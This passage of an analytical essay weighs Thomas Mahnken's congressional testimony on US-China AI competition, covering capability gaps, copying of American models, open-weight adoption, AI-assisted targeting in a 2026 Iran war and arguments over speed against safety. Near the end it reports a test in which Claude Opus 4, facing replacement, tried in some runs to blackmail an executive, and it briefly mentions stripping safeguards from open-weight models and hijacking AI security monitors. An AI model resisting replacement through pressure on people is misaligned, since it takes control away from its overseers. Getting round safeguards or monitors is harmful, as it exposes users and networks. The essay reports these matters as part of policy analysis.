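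Other sources give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound trivial. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7 per cent apart. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3 per cent in October. These figures do not contradict the estimates in months, because a percentage compares scores on a given day, while a lag measures how long ago American models reached the score that Chinese models have now. Where all the leading models score well, a difference of 3 per cent can take many months to make up.

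A steady lag fits Mahnken's claim but does not prove it, because a laboratory doing original work with fewer chips would also trail. A joint report by two House committees offers more direct evidence of copying (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). It says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and replicate their abilities. This is the poaching Mahnken warned about, carried out partly through American companies' own products. Chinese companies also improve what they absorb, as his definition allows. For example, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to use than other models of similar capability.

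The joint report argues that nobody can now assume that China is "safely six months behind", particularly in cybersecurity. Its main example is a Zhipu model that, according to an American developer, could build complete cyber attacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That gap is still close to six months. The more important change is that Zhipu published its model's weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download the model and cheaply strip out its safeguards. Comparing public releases also has a limit, because American companies may hold back their strongest models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

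Whether a lead of several months matters depends on what AI turns out to be. Torres told the hearing that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century. If he is right, a few months could decide the contest, but they matter very little to a company that wants a cheaper way to answer customers' questions. Mahnken thinks nobody can predict AI's course, so he has no way to choose between these cases.

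### Adoption against invention

A rival view is that a country gains more from using AI widely than from inventing the best models. A model slightly behind the frontier but cheap and easy to adapt can spread through far more businesses and public services than an expensive frontier model. On this view, a fast follower may not be at a disadvantage.

The behaviour of American companies lends the argument some support. Smalley (2026) reported on 20 November, in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, that the joint House investigation had found start-ups and large corporations adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that China had tried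 to make foreign users dependent on its open models because it was more limited at the frontier. That would be a competitive strategy in Mahnken's sense, aimed at the United States. It would also threaten the American lead in global engagement, which, according to *The Decisive Decade*, would have an outsized influence on the outcome.

The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese AI models to Huawei equipment. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison exaggerates how firmly the models lock in their users. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if Beijing restricts later versions, and the committee says that replacing a model can take months, whereas removing network equipment took years. The committee is more convincing when it warns about hidden behaviour that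 ordinary tests may miss and about licences that now require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

People who say that adoption decides the contest may mean either that a country should use AI widely or that other countries should use its AI. American companies that save money by using Chinese models help the United States in the first sense but China in the second. The committee is worried about the second, as was Mahnken when he told the House Select Committee on the CCP that America should offer its allies a democratic alternative to Chinese technology, with "greater sovereignty for our partners". It is hard to sell allies on sovereignty, however, when customers can run the Chinese model on their own computers but cannot do the same with most of the leading American ones.

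Mahnken does not rely on invention alone, since he called for government demand to support adoption as well as development. But *The Decisive Decade* had already found that the Pentagon was slow to adopt commercial technology, and it quoted a former official who said it took 16 years to turn an idea into a working capability. At that pace, even a large lead in invention would do little for the armed forces.

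Congress has begun to respond with a bill that would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The joint report also recommends an American open-weight programme. Competitive American open models could win back customers at home and abroad, but they would also be available to Chinese developers, the gap Beall described in 2025.

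## Military AI, and speed against safety

Mahnken expects the American and Chinese armed forces to use AI differently because they think about war differently. The PLA "embraces a scientific approach to military affairs", he told the House Select Committee on the CCP, so it will want AI that gives commanders the "optimum" solution to a problem. Americans treat war as more of an art and put people at its centre. In his written testimony, Mahnken added that the American outlook includes caution about new technology. He returned to the contrast when members questioned him, and it led him to argue that China might start a war because its leaders trusted AI too much.

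### Miscalculation and deterrence

Representative Zach Nunn said that China had tested a system called AI Commander that could generate 10,000 battle plans in under a minute. Mahnken replied that the Communist Party and the PLA were betting that AI would tell them "how to crack Taiwan", while Americans were betting that it would help people make better-informed judgements. He worried less that the Chinese were right than that they might "delude themselves" about what AI would let them do, which he said could lead them "to not win a war but get into a war".

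Deterrence by denial depends on the rival's own estimate of its chances. Chinese leaders who believed their plan would succeed could attack even if Taiwan and the United States had forces strong enough to defeat an invasion. More weapons would prevent this only if they changed that estimate. Constant surveillance, the idea behind deterrence by detection, would also do little to prevent an attack, because a government that expects to win quickly has less reason to care about being watched.

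Leaders misjudged wars long before they had computers, often because subordinates told them what they wanted to hear. A program might produce a less biased forecast than a general who fears for his career, and a pessimistic forecast would strengthen deterrence. But people choose the program's data and assumptions, and China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so it has little recent combat to check the forecasts against. Mahnken's scenario is plausible, though he gave the committee no evidence that Chinese leaders would act on a computer's forecast.

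In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) drew on more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. All three work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Several requests are for decision aids that would collect news, social media and business data, forecast political events and help commanders plan a response. Another is for software to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

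According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA lacks trust in its officers' decisions and hopes that such systems will compensate. That supports Mahnken, because an army that doubts its officers has a reason to defer to software. Probasco and colleagues share his worry and warn that relying too heavily on these systems could make miscalculation and escalation more likely.

Other details in the records weaken his case. Most of the budgets are small, the deadlines are often three to six months, and the authors found no requests for major weapons. This looks more like an army experimenting, with low expectations of any one project, than one that has already staked its plans on AI. The requests leave out anything classified, and they show only what the PLA wanted to buy, not whether the products worked or whether a general would trust them.

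Mahnken's account of how the PLA thinks about information fits the records better. He said the party came to power partly through propaganda and treats influencing minds and winning battles as one enterprise, while Americans separate the two. One request in the records is for a system to gather video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages as raw material for deepfakes.

Probasco and colleagues think that if Beijing comes to rely on software to interpret world events, Washington will need new ways to send it military and diplomatic signals. This would complicate Mahnken's proposals for selective disclosure, which assume that Chinese officials interpret what the United States reveals. A program that collects public reports might miss a subtle signal or take a bluff literally. Probasco and colleagues recommend talks with China on the responsible use of decision aids, although they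 doubt the talks would produce a binding agreement.

### American practice in the war with Iran

The American half of Mahnken's contrast now looks less accurate. In the 2026 war with Iran, the US military relied on the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and other intelligence to help find and rank targets. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have struck before they had it. Anthropic's model Claude, running inside Maven, helped generate the first day's target list, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*.

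The campaign reached 13,000 targets in 38 days. Breaking Defense reported that Pentagon users were going through 20 billion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write). GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander for the region, as saying that AI helped his forces make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". A military using AI this way does not seem slow to take risks with new technology.

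It is less clear whether people stayed at the centre. A thousand targets in a day is one every minute and a half, which leaves little time for judgement even with many teams working at once. The White House said that all the targets were legitimate. But according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the New York Times and other outlets reported the destruction of civilian facilities, and critics blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors and unnecessary civilian casualties. This is hard to prove, since air forces also hit the wrong buildings before they had AI. Experts cited by The Decoder warned of "cognitive off-loading", in which the people making decisions feel detached from the consequences. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that militaries may sacrifice human consideration for speed as AI tools become normal.

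So the temptation to trust AI too much is not unique to China. CSET's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* notes that research finds tendencies both to mistrust technology and to trust it too much. At the hearing, Nunn agreed with Mahnken and then said that the United States faced the same challenge. Mahnken's contrast could still hold for the decision to go to war, which the targeting figures don't cover. But a military that can strike a thousand targets in a day may also overestimate what the strikes will achieve.

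### Mosaic Warfare

Mahnken's own think tank had already published a design for American forces that gives software a large part in command. Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020), in *Mosaic Warfare*, a CSBA study paid for by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, argued that the United States should try to make faster and better decisions than its opponent instead of wearing down the opponent's forces. (The first author is Bryan Clark, a former submariner, and not Jack Clark of Anthropic.)

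They would replace some large, expensive units with many smaller ones with fewer functions. For example, a frigate and several uncrewed vessels might replace three destroyers. The commander enters the tasks and an estimate of the enemy's strength. The control software then works out which units it can communicate with, collects data on what each could contribute, simulates different combinations and proposes one or more plans. The commander picks a plan or changes the tasks and tries again. The enemy has to work out what each group is for while the make-up of the force keeps changing.

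The authors call this "human command and machine control". They expect commanders to examine the software's plans closely at first and to accept them more readily once it has a good record. But in CSBA's three wargames, the players tended to accept the plans straight away, "without significant question or analysis". The authors attribute this to the simplified software used in the game. They may be right, but players who knew the software was crude had good reason to doubt its plans.

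The real software would search combinations of units and tactics exhaustively. It might recommend a plan with a lower calculated chance of success than standard tactics because the enemy would not expect it. Such a plan closely resembles the "clever stratagem" that Mahnken told Congress the Chinese were looking for.

Clark and colleagues also think such a force may deter better than a conventional one. An opponent can answer a conventional force by building more and better weapons, and may become confident enough to attack. It has no such obvious answer to a force that keeps rearranging itself. But their design conflicts with Mahnken's concern about miscalculation, because it deliberately confuses the opponent about American forces, while denial depends on Chinese leaders understanding that they would lose. Uncertainty might deter a cautious leader, but it might not deter one who believed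 his software could see through the confusion.

### RAND's four competitions

Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) examined the military effects of AI more broadly in a RAND study, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. The four competitions are quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. They advise the US military to use AI for mass, deception, cyber resilience and mission command, in which senior officers set the aim and local commanders decide how to achieve it.

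The case for mass relies on the Lanchester square law, a First World War-era equation in which a force's strength is proportional to the quality of its units and to the square of their number, provided they can all fight at once. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes RAND's example of 300 advanced autonomous jets fighting 950 cheap drones, with each jet nine times as lethal as a drone. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 surviving.

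RAND estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would. If the 300 jets cost as much as J-20s, the 950 drones would together cost about a third less. Jacob Heim, who co-wrote the study, had earlier warned against judging a weapon by its purchase price, and the study includes running costs. Robotic aircraft need no pilot training, and a military could store them for years, like missiles. Cheap drones could therefore be a good way to impose costs, but China's manufacturing base may let it build them faster than the United States can.

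The findings on hiding are the best technical support for Mahnken's argument about overconfidence. AI can combine reports from many sensors, but an opponent can use AI to manage decoys, to fake radio traffic and to move troops when no satellite is overhead. Combining conflicting reports is an NP-hard problem, and no known method solves such problems quickly in every case. A program also cannot analyse information it does not have, so a commander who expects a perfect answer will be easy to deceive.

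Heitzenrater and colleagues expect mission command to survive because units at the front know things that headquarters does not. If the PLA's distrust of its officers leads it to centralise command around AI, it could lose much of that knowledge. In cyberspace, AI may favour defenders by helping them write software with fewer flaws, according to ScienceBlog, although an attacker who took over an AI security monitor could gain access to the whole network. According to the study, reorganising the armed forces is as much of a challenge as the technology. Mahnken's history of the 1990s suggests the same, since the services relabelled old programmes as a revolution.

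### Data centres as targets

Mahnken also warned the committee that data centres are "big, valuable infrastructure" and that, judging by past information revolutions, they are "going to be targets". He did not say who might attack them or how.

Three months earlier, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had based a theory of deterrence on such attacks in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that if one state seemed close to dominating the others through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyber attacks or, if those failed, with physical strikes on data centres. Because each state can expect this, none should count on succeeding in a bid for dominance. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction".

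In Mahnken's terms this is mainly denial. Like other forms of denial, it requires each side to judge the other correctly, here by knowing how close the rival is to superintelligence. A false alarm could lead to an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. The theory also fits poorly with his advice to sustain an American advantage over the long term, because a large enough advantage would provoke the sabotage.

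### How much speed safety costs

When a member asked what serious mistakes Congress might make, Mahnken named both letting the free market rule and overregulating. He leaned towards speed. When Representative Dusty Johnson asked whether giving safety too much priority could slow the country down, Mahnken replied "Absolutely". His greater worry was that Americans would "tie ourselves in knots" over everything that might happen.

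Mahnken acknowledged the risks of AI, comparing it to the nuclear revolution, when terrible things were also possible, but said the United States should "move forward in a responsible way". He trusted the country's democratic values and high-trust society to keep it responsible, but proposed no specific rule or test. When Representative Seth Moulton asked which norms an international agreement on AI must contain, Mahnken said "we are so far from that" because AI's course was so uncertain. When pressed, he admitted he didn't have an answer. He thought it best for the United States to lead its allies towards a democratic way of using AI.

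Mark Beall saw the same uncertainty as a reason to prepare immediately. He called the race to superintelligence "humanity against time", because people might lose control of such a system whichever country built it. He wanted a classified government programme to measure that risk. If uncontrollable AI seemed imminent, he would hold a narrow dialogue with China about safeguards that each side could verify. His red line was an AI system that could build its own successors.

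Beall also doubted that rules must slow AI development. By his account, the United States regulated nuclear energy too loosely, had an accident, and then overreacted and lost much of the industry. He thought sensible federal rules could prevent the same thing from happening with AI. He pointed out that the lead depends on the two countries' relative speeds, so the United States could take more care if it also slowed China down.

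Jack Clark told the committee that winning the race was necessary but not sufficient: "We have to get safety right." He described a test in which Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's emails. The emails implied that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. In some runs the model tried to blackmail the executive.

Clark told Johnson that he saw no trade-off so far between safety and speed. He said seat belts and airbags had enlarged the market for cars, and reliable AI would sell better too. But when Representative Ro Khanna asked about compulsory outside checks for high-risk uses, Clark said the question illustrated the challenge of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible", and thought it was too early to decide. The second answer is more convincing, because customers will pay for AI that does not fail them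 but have less reason to pay for precautions that mainly protect other people.

### The debate in China

Mahnken told Johnson he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" about risk in China, but the public record already showed that there was one. In November 2023, at Britain's AI safety summit, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. In September 2024 a Chinese national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework that listed AI escaping human control among possible dangers. Two months later Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

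Official statements do not show that Chinese developers are careful. Clark told the same hearing that DeepSeek tested whether its models conformed to party doctrine and did no safety work beyond that, although he was describing a competitor. Mahnken may be right that concern about risk will not slow China down much, but he made a stronger claim than that.

### A danger that does not come from a rival

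Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their AI systems and affect the whole world, even if the United States managed its own well. Her time ran out, so she asked the witnesses to reply in writing.

Mahnken's framework does not easily answer her question. All four of his families of strategy work by influencing another government, but an AI system that escapes control has no government behind it to deter. A strategy could also pass his tests of success while hurrying both countries into building something neither could control, just as it could pass them while making war more likely.

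The best reply on Mahnken's behalf is that under the framework, planners choose their contests, keep their aims limited and watch for unwanted effects, rather than compete in everything. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis and later agreed on limits to nuclear weapons while the Cold War continued. A planner could likewise treat the loss of control over AI as a disaster that both governments want to avoid, and use an American lead to allow time for safety testing. Beall's proposals come close to this. But the reply works only if the United States would use its lead for safety, and Mahnken's advice to Congress was mostly about not going too slowly.

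Mahnken relies on American culture to balance speed against safety, but a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon suggests that Americans would struggle to agree on where the limits should be. Anthropic insisted on safeguards to keep its AI out of autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. Hegseth held that no contractor could dictate how the military used its weapons, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sued the Pentagon over what he considered an unfair punishment. The Trump administration banned the company from government systems hours before the bombing of Iran began, The Decoder reported, yet the military kept using Claude.
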